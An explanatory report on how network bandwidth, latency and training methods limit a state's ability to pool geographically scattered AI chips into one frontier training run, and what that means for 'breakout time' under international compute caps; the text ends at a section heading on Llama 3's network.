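# Networking limits on pooling scattered AI chips into one training run

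## Breakout time and what it means to pool chips

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips work on a single calculation and exchange intermediate results throughout, so companies usually put them in one building or campus with dense wiring between them. A country may own just as many chips but have them scattered across dozens of data centers that different owners built for different purposes, with only ordinary telecom lines between them. Proposed international agreements would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If a country with scattered chips left such an agreement or openly broke it, the lack of a suitable network could delay its training of a model above the cap. The length of the delay would depend on how much data the chips must exchange,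 how quickly the country could get equipment to carry it, and how much newer training methods reduce the need to exchange data.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would take to train a prohibited model after deciding to exceed an agreed limit. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* traces the term to the multilateral nuclear talks with Iran, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to keep that time at 12 months or more for over a decade (*Appendix D*). It had been two to three months under the interim deal of November 2013 (*Section 3*).

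The Iranian figure covered only the material. Building a usable weapon would have taken at least several more months. Analysts used a separate term, "sneak-out", for a bomb program in secret facilities. The AI counterpart of breakout is a state using chips that everyone knows it owns. This open case may be more worrying than the hidden one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese slowdown, rates the breakdown of a deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years.

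Writers on AI agreements have taken up the idea but use it to measure different things. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that resumes two years in needs only 5.74 months because its stock of chips has kept growing. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates for any real country. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) doesn't use the term breakout but reasons the same way, recommending four months' notice for withdrawal from a cap on training compute. This is meant to give members time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the chips and begun to build facilities for them, since the fastest frontier data center so far took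 about four months to build. A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, adopts the Iranian model directly. It calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured to the point when AI can improve itself autonomously or carry out biological attacks on people. The target is long to allow for error, and the proposal's author would accept an estimate of three years that turned out to be one.

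All three account for how much computing power a state has or could soon have, but none adjusts for chips spread across many places.

### What happens in a training run

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Kimi K3, a recent open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the networks that join accelerators.

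Training improves the parameters in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute which way and how far to move each parameter. This list of adjustments is the gradient, and it has as many entries as the model has parameters. To go faster, engineers run many copies of the model side by side, each on its own share of the batch, so each computes a slightly different gradient. The chips then average these gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, and every copy applies the same average before the next step begins. In synchronous training, the usual kind, no copy may run ahead of the others, so one slow link can hold up every chip.

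A single copy of a large model does not fit on one chip. Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, over 128 chips. Those chips have to pass partial results to one another many times within each training step, and this exchange tolerates much less delay than averaging gradients between copies. The difference matters for pooling scattered chips because a site with a few hundred chips can hold a whole copy and need only send gradients to the other sites.

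The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in it. A common rule of thumb is that this total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for counting chips, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Assuming that the chips sustain 40 percent of peak, Xu and colleagues calculate that 18,478 H100s would finish such a run in 60 days. Meta reported using more than 16,000 H100s to train the model.

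These figures also show why a breakout time must be stated for a specific target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. At the same 40 percent utilization, 18,478 H100s would pass that threshold in under two days, and a single site with 500 would pass it in about two months. Dispersing chips across sites of that size therefore offers no protection at this threshold. Dispersal can only matter for a target too large for any single site to reach in a reasonable time, such as a model at or beyond the current frontier.

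### Bandwidth, latency and the tiers of connection

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to get across. Xu and colleagues approximate the time for an exchange by adding the two effects:

time ≈ (number of rounds × latency per round) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

On a 1,000 km fiber link with a capacity of 1.6 terabits per second, light takes about 5 milliseconds to cover the distance. A terabyte of data takes another 5 seconds to transmit, so latency adds almost nothing to the total. For a one-kilobyte message, latency is almost the entire transfer time. More fiber and equipment would speed up the terabyte transfer but not the kilobyte one. The delay from small messages can be reduced only by shortening the distance or communicating in fewer rounds.

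Engineers sort the connections among AI chips into tiers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* puts scale-up links inside a rack, scale-out links between the racks of a data center, and scale-across links between data centers. Gordon Allan of Siemens EDA compares scale-up to the wiring within one brain and scale-out to conversation among ten people in a room. The boundaries can shift, and companies in China, where individual chips are weaker, may stretch the scale-up network over two or three racks.

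| Tier | Typical distance | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Within a rack, sometimes a few racks | About 1,800 GB/s each way per chip | A few to tens of microseconds for a complete exchange within a group |
| Scale-out | Within a data center | About 200 GB/s each way per chip | 7 to 15 times the in-rack figure |
| Scale-across | From 500 m to hundreds of miles | Whatever the owner has installed | 30 times the in-rack figure between neighboring buildings; about 5 milliseconds one way at 1,000 km |
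| Public internet | Any | Roughly 0.1 GB/s on a one-gigabit office line | Often tens of milliseconds or more, and irregular |

The bandwidths in the first two rows are for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 3.6 terabytes per second for each chip inside the rack and 1.6 terabits per second for its connection to other racks. A byte is eight bits, and the in-rack figure counts both directions, so the ratio is about nine to one. Chips already in a national stock will mostly be older, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that the previous generation had half the bandwidth both within and between racks.

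The latency multiples come from Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes a network for more than 100,000 chips in several nearby buildings. The paper also reports that the network between buildings is oversubscribed by 1:2.8, so if every chip sends data between buildings at once, each gets a little over a third of its normal rate. For longer distances, NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* gives a latency of 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber. These longer links have no typical bandwidth per chip. Two data centers a hundred kilometers apart may share a thick bundle of fiber or a single leased line, and which one they have can't be inferred from the number of chips at either end.

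Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that the public internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*). A one-gigabit internet connection has about 1/1,600 of the bandwidth that a single Vera Rubin chip has to other racks.

### Pooling

Pooling chips means using accelerators at two or more sites in the same training run, so that the work at every site improves one shared set of parameters. A site here is one data center, or one campus whose buildings share a dense network. Pooling efficiency, the measure of success, is the useful training compute that the scattered chips deliver divided by what they would deliver in one cluster.

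A state that owns enough chips to train a large model quickly must also be able to pool them. Suppose it has 18,480 H100s split equally among ten sites. In theory, they have enough computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, but a single site would need 600 days. If all ten sites ran separate jobs at full speed for 60 days, the state would have ten models, each trained with a tenth of the compute. The comparison with uranium fails here because two enrichment plants can work without any contact and combine their product at the end, while chips on a synchronous run have to combine their work at every step.

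Serving users from many sites is not evidence of pooling either. A finished model runs as independent copies, and Xu and colleagues note that these copies do not normally communicate with one another while producing an answer. Meta can serve Llama 3.1 405B from 16 H100s. A country could therefore run a national chatbot from fifty cities over ordinary lines and still be unable to train the next model across any two of them.

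### A late start and a slower run

Dispersal can delay a state before the run starts, while it waits for switches, fiber and optical transceivers (the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back). It can also lengthen the run itself, because chips sit idle until data arrives from other sites, or because a training method that sends less data between sites improves the model less for the same amount of computation. A run that would last 60 days in one cluster lasts 75 days at a pooling efficiency of 80 percent. If the links also took 90 days to install, the total delay is 105 days.

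The wait for links is the same for a short run and a long one, whereas the slowdown grows with the length of the run. A state can shorten the wait by starting at once on poor links, or reduce the slowdown by holding out for better ones. Fiber between data centers has many civilian uses, so a state could also install the links before breakout, while it still honors the cap. Alternatively, it could truck the chips to one new site. The building times that Finke cites, about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale, suggest a rough ceiling on how long dispersal could delay a state able to build that fast.

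### The argument in four premises

The case that dispersal buys time runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.
2. Scattered sites lack links that can carry this traffic.
3. Such links take a long time to obtain.
4. No training method can do without them.

If all four hold, dispersal adds substantially to breakout time.

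Cruzes, an optical network engineer, goes further in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), calling frontier training "inherently site-bound" and arguing that latency would keep it so no matter how much bandwidth connected distant data centers. If the chips can tolerate a round trip of only 1 millisecond, the speed of light in fiber confines the cluster to a radius of about 50 km. That limit suits chips that share one copy of a model, but it seems too strict for much of the other traffic, because copies that average their gradients once per step can wait longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a design by Meta's engineers that relies on this. It keeps each copy inside one data center, and only the exchange between copies crosses to other buildings. Those buildings are close together, so the design doesn't show what would happen at 1,000 km. It does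 mean that latency alone doesn't prove training must stay at one site, and that bandwidth, which a state can buy, matters a great deal.

The remaining evidence is mixed. Transformer reports that linking many small sites would take huge amounts of fiber and large construction projects, which supports the third premise. Yet companies evidently think the links are worth having. The same article quotes the analyst Dylan Patel on Microsoft's deals, worth more than $10 billion, with fiber companies to connect its data centers, and notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers at undisclosed distances. The fourth premise is the easiest to refute, because a single good method would be enough. One candidate is DiLoCo, which lets sites work alone for a while before they merge results. By the time of the article, developers had used it on a model of 10 billion parameters,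 far smaller than frontier models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, also needs fewer exchanges than training on a fixed body of text.

One premise can be true when another is false. A state that already has good links does not have to wait for them and faces only whatever slowdown distance causes. A state without good links may still be able to start at once if a low-traffic method works at the scale it needs, but it would train less efficiently.

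How much delay is "substantial" depends on the agreement. If the target is two or three years, an extra three months is a modest gain. But in Gan's example, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable once the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. Two years into the pause it has fallen to 5.74 months, so three more months would bring it back above the threshold.

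## How much data the chips in a training run must exchange

The chips in a frontier training run exchange large amounts of data throughout. Engineers have five ways to divide a run among chips and usually combine several. Each creates its own kind of traffic. Most of the traffic has to stay among neighboring chips. The links between scattered sites need to carry only the rest, which is a small share of the total but still far more than an ordinary telecom line can handle.

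### Five ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms and passes to the next. The length of the list is the model's width. The forward pass goes through the layers in order to produce a prediction, and the backward pass goes through them in reverse to compute the gradient.

Data parallelism is the name for dividing each batch among copies of the model, which average their gradients once per step.

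Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different chips. Each stage sends its activations to the next, and the corresponding gradients return to the previous stage during the backward pass. If the whole batch moved through at once, only one stage would be busy at a time, so engineers split the batch into micro-batches that follow one another. With p stages and m micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. That is 47 percent with eight stages and eight micro-batches, and 10 percent with 64 micro-batches. Newer schedules eliminate most of the remaining idle time.

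Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a single layer. Each chip then has only part of a result, and the chips must combine their parts before any can continue. Combining them typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the traffic for a small model, about the size of GPT-2, on eight chips. Tensor parallelism requires a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Data parallelism requires one 256-megabyte all-reduce per step.

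Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It places the experts on different chips, so tokens travel to the experts' chips and back in every such layer. Context parallelism, which some papers call sequence parallelism, divides a long text among chips. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises using it when long texts produce too many activations to fit in memory. Each token's result depends on other tokens in the text, so these chips must also communicate in every layer.

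*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much traffic each method generates in training an in-house Huawei mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters.

| Method | Divides | Sends | How often | Share of traffic | Tolerates distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | 52.9% | No |
| Context | Long texts | Intermediate results for other tokens | Every layer | 44.1% | No |
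| Expert | Experts within a layer | Tokens' activations | Every expert layer | 1.5% | Poorly |
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | 1.3% | Best |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Activations and their gradients | Every micro-batch, at each boundary | 0.1% | Fairly well |

Tensor and context parallelism generate 97 percent of the traffic in figures Huawei used to justify a network with most of its bandwidth between neighboring chips. The shares vary with the model and the setup. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.3 percent of traffic at Meta, which runs data parallelism between buildings, crosses from one building to another.

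### Adding up gradients around a ring

The simplest way to average gradients is for every participant to send its whole gradient to every other participant. With 1,000 participants, each would send 999 copies. In a ring all-reduce, each participant sends less than two copies' worth of data to get the same result.

Suppose four participants stand in a ring, and each cuts its gradient into pieces A, B, C and D. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) walks through this case:

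1. Participant 1 sends its piece A to participant 2. At the same moment, 2 sends its B to 3, 3 sends its C to 4, and 4 sends its D to 1.
2. Each adds the piece it received to its own matching piece and passes the sum to the next participant.
3. After three rounds, every participant holds the complete sum of one piece. Participant 4 has A, for example.
4. The complete sums then travel around the ring for three more rounds, each participant keeping a copy, until everyone has all four.

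Each participant has sent six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times its gradient. For n participants and a gradient of size M, the formula is:

data sent by each participant = 2(n − 1)/n × M

This equals M for two participants and 1.8 M for ten, and it never reaches 2 M. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that, under any schedule, at least one participant must send this much if the participants do all the adding themselves. Network switches that add up data as it passes through can roughly halve the load, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) note in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

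The participants can be whole sites. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips over its local network and then sends a single total to the others. A site with 500 chips therefore needs as fast a link as one with 50,000. This puts a state whose chips sit in many small facilities at a disadvantage.

The number of rounds also grows with the number of sites. A ring of 50 sites takes 98 rounds, so a delay of 5 milliseconds per round would add about half a second to every step. The sites can instead pass sums up and down a branching tree, which takes about 11 rounds for 50 sites. But Avesani and colleagues explain that links near the root of the tree can become bottlenecks, so the ring usually works better for large gradients.

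### Two sites and a trillion parameters

Exchanging gradients between two sites takes about the gradient size divided by the bandwidth, plus one signal delay. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with one trillion parameters has a gradient of 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or two bytes, per entry. Each site must send 2 TB and receive 2 TB in every step. At 1,000 km, the signal delay of 5 milliseconds is too short to matter.

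The chips' computing time per step depends on the batch size. Suppose a batch contains 60 million tokens, which is realistic given that DeepSeek v3 used up to 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. One step then takes 6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the two sites together have 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak, they finish the step in 9 seconds.

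| Link between the sites | Time to exchange gradients | Full step, computing first and then exchanging | Full step, overlapping the two | Pooling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 44 hours | 44 hours | Below 0.01% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 49 seconds | 43 seconds | 18–21% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 10.6 seconds | About 9 seconds | 85% to nearly 100% |

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which here means 20 trillion tokens and about 333,000 steps. One cluster would take 35 days. Two sites would take five and a half to six months if joined at 400 Gbit/s, and about 1,700 years at 100 Mbit/s. Ordinary internet lines suit only tiny models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, keeping each exchange under ten minutes limits the model to about 600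 million parameters with 32-bit gradients.

Overlap is possible because the backward pass starts at the last layer. Once the chips have that layer's gradient, they can send it while they work on the earlier layers. Only the first layer's gradient, which is computed last, has to be exchanged after the backward pass ends. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 6 seconds in this example, so a link of 2.7 Tbit/s could complete almost the entire exchange during it. Two of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips together have more bandwidth than that to other racks. Without overlap, keeping the slowdown to 5 percent would take about 36 Tbit/s.

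Six seconds is the best case, though. If the chips process their share of the batch in four equal micro-batches and add up the gradients, the totals are final only during the last backward pass. That leaves 1.5 seconds for the exchange, so the link must carry about 11 Tbit/s.

The bandwidth required depends on how fast the pooled chips compute and how many tokens they process per step, but not on the number of parameters, because doubling the size of a dense model doubles both the gradient and the computation. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 would take 90 seconds per step. At 400 Gbit/s, the 40-second exchange would fit within the 60-second backward pass, so the chips would spend almost no time waiting for it. But the run would last nearly a year.

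Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across scattered chips with data parallelism, because the chips must exchange gradients for every parameter even though each token uses only a fraction of them. Epoch AI imagines a future model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. For the same amount of computation, it would produce 18 times as much gradient data as a dense model.

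Other ways of dividing the dense model between the two sites would put more traffic on the link. If the model has 130 layers and a width of 25,000, placing half the layers at each site (pipeline parallelism) would send 3 TB of activations one way for the whole batch and 3 TB of gradients back. That is more traffic than data parallelism requires, but still feasible. For mixture-of-experts models, pipeline parallelism can require less traffic than data parallelism, because its traffic doesn't grow with the number of experts. Splitting every matrix across the sites would require 520 all-reduces of 3 TB, or about 1,560 TB per step, which would take 21 minutes at 10 Tbit/s. At 1,000 km, the 520 signal delays alone would add 2.6 seconds to each pass through the model, even with unlimited bandwidth.

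### Why larger batches help only up to a point

A state with only a slow link could put more text into each step. The gradient is 2 TB whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the number of exchanges needed for a given amount of text. To hide a 40-second exchange, the backward pass must last at least 40 seconds and the whole computation at least 60, which requires a batch of 400 million tokens.

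A batch this large probably wastes much of its text. A gradient computed from a sample of text is an estimate, and a larger sample reduces its random error. While this error is large, doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful, so the model reaches the same quality in about half as many steps. *Power Lines* (2025) calls this "perfect scaling". Once the estimate is good, adding more text usually changes the direction of the step very little. These diminishing returns begin at the critical batch size, which *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines as the size up to which larger batches leave progress per token roughly unchanged.

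A formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 shows how quickly the returns diminish:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

A step makes half the maximum possible progress at the critical batch size and 80 percent at four times that size. Quadrupling the batch therefore cuts the number of steps by only 37.5 percent and multiplies the total computation by 2.5. This could still be worthwhile for a state with many chips and little bandwidth, but it is an inefficient way to save on fiber. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also warns that training with the largest feasible batch can be suboptimal.

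The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. *Power Lines* quotes an earlier fit, made with a model of 302 million parameters, that puts it at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for D training tokens, or 41 million for 20 trillion. Epoch AI extrapolates from later work to 1.1 billion for a run of 2,000 trillion tokens, with the critical size growing roughly as the square root of the amount of text, which implies about 110 million for 20 trillion. The example's batch of 60 million lies between these estimates, whereas 400 million is roughly four to ten times too large. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond small experiments, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

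Merrill and colleagues measured the critical size directly. They took saved versions of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from different points in training, continued each for 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and checked which sizes made the results worse. For both models, the critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 17 million tokens. A run should therefore begin with small batches, which require the most frequent exchanges relative to computation. By raising the batch size in stages, they trained the smaller model slightly better than before with 43 percent fewer steps. The usual estimate of the critical size, based on the random variation in gradients, was far too low. McCandlish's formula is therefore more useful for showing the general pattern than for calculating actual values.

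The critical size also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW did worse as batches grew beyond its critical size, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. In the two-site example, a batch of that size would lower the bandwidth needed with full overlap from 2.7 to 1.6 Tbit/s. The largest of these experiments used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so they don't show what would happen in frontier training runs. Lowering the bandwidth requirement much further would probably take methods that send updates rarely or compress them.

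### The 2024 estimate of where training stops scaling

Data exchange also limits how large a run can get inside a single cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to calculate that limit. Their simulator starts from a run's size in FLOP and uses published rules to infer the model's shape and batch size. It then tests different ways of dividing the work among chips to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulated chips never fail, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

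To finish a larger run in the same three months, a developer needs more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Smaller pieces require moving more data per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. Eventually chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For dense models trained on H100s in groups of eight, with a slower network between groups, the simulator showed utilization falling below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once runs exceeded about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That was about 100 times the size of the largest run at the time, and developers were expected to reach it in about three years.

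A harder limit, the "latency wall", comes from operations that must happen one after another. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a short derivation. A model with N parameters, trained on 20N tokens in batches of B, takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes forward and backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction and a delay after each one. The run therefore lasts at least:

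20N/B × 4 × number of layers × delay

With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months to train, a model can't have more than about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't shorten the delays.

Both limits now look too low, mainly because of batch size. In the simplified version of the model, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. Raising the batch size from 4 million tokens to the 60 million of the two-site example would raise both limits by a factor of 225 if nothing else changed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph recognized that batch size was the crucial unknown. Under a rule from DeepSeek that has batch size growing faster, their efficiency threshold rose to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. Epoch AI applied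 a different rule, published days before their paper, and got 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Nvidia now connects 72 chips in a rack at speeds it once offered only within groups of eight, and Liao and colleagues describe a Huawei design with a high-bandwidth network for up to about 8,000 chips. In the 2024 simulations, connecting any number of H100s at the speed available within a group of eight raised the threshold for dense models to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and also cutting all delays tenfold raised it to 5 × 10^31. Faster chips lower the threshold if networks don't improve as much. The H100's threshold was slightly below the older A100's because its arithmetic had improved more than its connections.

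Bandwidth between sites would constrain a state with scattered chips long before either limit did. Grok 4's training run, the largest known when Epoch AI studied decentralized training, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of even the original threshold. The latency wall applies to chips that must wait for one another at every layer, whereas chips using data parallelism incur the network delay only about twice per step. Over the 333,000 steps of the two-site example, two delays of 5 milliseconds per step add up to less than an hour.

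## The network inside one data center

Before a site can join a pooled run, its own chips must work as a cluster. Even chips in the same building need a scale-out network, or fabric, to communicate with chips outside their own server or rack.

A data center for AI usually has two networks. In Cisco's terms, the front-end network connects servers to the outside world, and the back-end network connects them to one another. A data center with only a front-end network can answer users' questions, but its chips have no fast route to each other.

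### Leaf, spine and core

No switch has enough ports for tens of thousands of chips, so engineers arrange switches in tiers, usually as a Clos network, also known as a fat tree. Each chip in a training cluster normally has its own network card, which sends data at 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The card connects to a leaf switch, which serves one rack or a few. Spine switches join the leaf switches into a block of racks called a pod, and core switches join the pods. Data for a chip on the same leaf switch passes through only that switch. Data for a chip in another pod passes through five switches, going up through leaf, spine and core, then down through spine and leaf.

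A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send at full speed at the same time, each to a chip anywhere else in the network. This requires each leaf and spine switch to have as much capacity to the layer above as to the layer below. A 64-port leaf would use 32 ports for network cards and 32 for spines. If it used 48 for cards and 16 for spines, it would be oversubscribed 3:1, and if all its chips sent data beyond the leaf at once, each would get a third of its normal rate.

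### Counting switches and transceivers

With 64-port switches, a non-blocking network of two tiers can connect 2,048 chips, because each spine reaches 64 leaves and each leaf serves 32 chips. It takes 64 leaves and 32 spines. Adding a third tier raises the limit to 65,536 chips and requires:

- 2,048 leaf switches, each serving 32 chips
- 2,048 spine switches, each with 32 ports facing down and 32 facing up
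- 1,024 core switches, with all 64 ports facing down

That makes 5,120 switches. There are 65,536 links between network cards and leaves, the same number between leaves and spines, and the same number between spines and cores, or 196,608 in total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists the same number of switches but only 131,072 links, because it excludes the links to the network cards.

An optical link needs a transceiver at each end. If every link is optical, the network needs 393,216 transceivers, or six per chip. One is in the network card and five are in switches, which matches the rule in *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) that a three-tier network uses five switch ports per connected machine. Wang, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Multi-Plane HyperX*, estimate that such a network costs $10,323 per network card, with transceivers making up about 70 percent of that,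 assuming $40,000 for a switch and $1,200 for a transceiver.

Several changes reduce the number of transceivers. Copper cables need none but reach only a few meters at these speeds, so they suit links between cards and a leaf switch in the same rack. A single module can also carry several links. Oversubscription removes some of the links and switches above the leaves. In *RailX* (2025), a two-tier network oversubscribed by 1:3 connects 3,072 chips instead of 2,048, at lower cost.

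Another option is to split each port into slower ones. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) can have 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 512 at 100 Gbit/s. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each 800 Gbit/s card has eight 100 Gbit/s links, each leading to a separate network called a plane. Every leaf can then serve 256 cards, and two tiers can connect 131,072 chips with two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches that a three-tier network needs.

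The same arithmetic gives these totals for 65,536 chips:

| Design | Switches | Transceivers per chip | Transceivers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all optical | 5,120 | 6 | 393,216 |
| Three tiers, copper between cards and leaves | 5,120 | 4 | 262,144 |
| The same, with two links per transceiver | 5,120 | 2 | 131,072 |
| Three tiers, all optical, oversubscribed 1:3 at the leaves | About 2,400 | 3.3 | About 218,000 |
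| Two tiers, eight planes, all optical, eight links per transceiver | 3,072 | 4 | 262,144 |

The savings don't all add up. A leaf that serves 256 cards covers several racks, so copper often can't reach it.

Larger clusters need still more equipment per chip if the switches stay the same. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) calculates that a conventional non-blocking network for a giant data center would need four tiers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between switches. A network of that size would connect about 800,000 chips. It would cost far more than the 10 percent of a data center's budget that commonly goes to networking. The paper also argues that a non-blocking network makes little sense at this scale because most traffic can stay local.

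### InfiniBand and Ethernet

InfiniBand and Ethernet dominate these networks. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. Ethernet is the general standard for data centers and has many suppliers. Both let a network card write into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The Ethernet version of this is called RoCE.

InfiniBand is faster than RoCE for small messages. In DeepSeek's measurements, a 64-byte message between machines connected to different leaf switches took 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 5.6 over RoCE. But InfiniBand equipment cost much more, and its switches typically had 64 ports, compared with 128 for RoCE.

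Ordinary Ethernet has a more serious problem with large transfers. Switches usually assign each stream of data to one path, and AI training produces a few very large streams. When two of them share a link, both slow down while other links sit idle. In a 64-chip test by Araujo and colleagues, RoCE with one stream per connection generally reached only half the possible speed in large all-reduces. Splitting each connection into 16 streams helped, but their own protocol, MRC, did better by spreading each transfer's packets over 256 paths. MRC also handled lost packets better, and its large transfers barely slowed when the network lost 0.1 percent of packets.

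Companies have trained on Ethernet despite these weaknesses. Meta had run RoCE clusters for four years, but none larger than 4,000 chips, while its InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000 (Meta, 2024). It then built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each, one with RoCE and one with InfiniBand. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers tuned the two to perform equally well on large training jobs. A state with enough equipment of either type could therefore use it, though mixing the two in one network would be awkward.

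### Switches and co-packaged optics in late 2026

The 51.2 Tbit/s switches in Araujo and colleagues' clusters are no longer the largest. Nvidia lists an Ethernet switch with twice their capacity, the SN6810, and one with eight times their capacity, the SN6800. The SN6800 combines four switch chips in one box and has 512 ports at 800 Gbit/s, so two tiers of these switches could connect 131,072 AI chips. Nvidia's newest InfiniBand switch has 144 ports at the same speed, enough to connect 10,368 AI chips in two tiers.

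All three use co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert electricity to light beside the switch chip, inside its package. In a conventional switch, the electrical signal first has to cross a circuit board to a transceiver at the front of the box. Nvidia puts the loss along that route at 22 decibels, which leaves less than 1 percent of the signal's power. Co-packaging reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40 percent, so the switch needs less power to restore the signal. It also needs only two lasers for every 1.6 Tbit/s instead of eight, according to slides from NVIDIA (2025). The slides put transceiver power at 40 megawatts in an AI data center with 100,000 servers, compared with 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud data center with as many servers.

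The technology is now on the market. The cloud company Lambda was among the first to put the InfiniBand version into production, in June 2026, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports that the Ethernet version has since entered full production. Nvidia says the Ethernet switches use a fifth of the power of conventional optics and run ten times as long between incidents, but customers have had little time to test these figures.

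In the all-optical network of 65,536 chips, co-packaged switches would replace five of the six transceivers per chip, leaving only the one in the network card. A state would then need fewer separate transceivers but would depend on the few companies that can make the switches.

### The network that trained Llama 3

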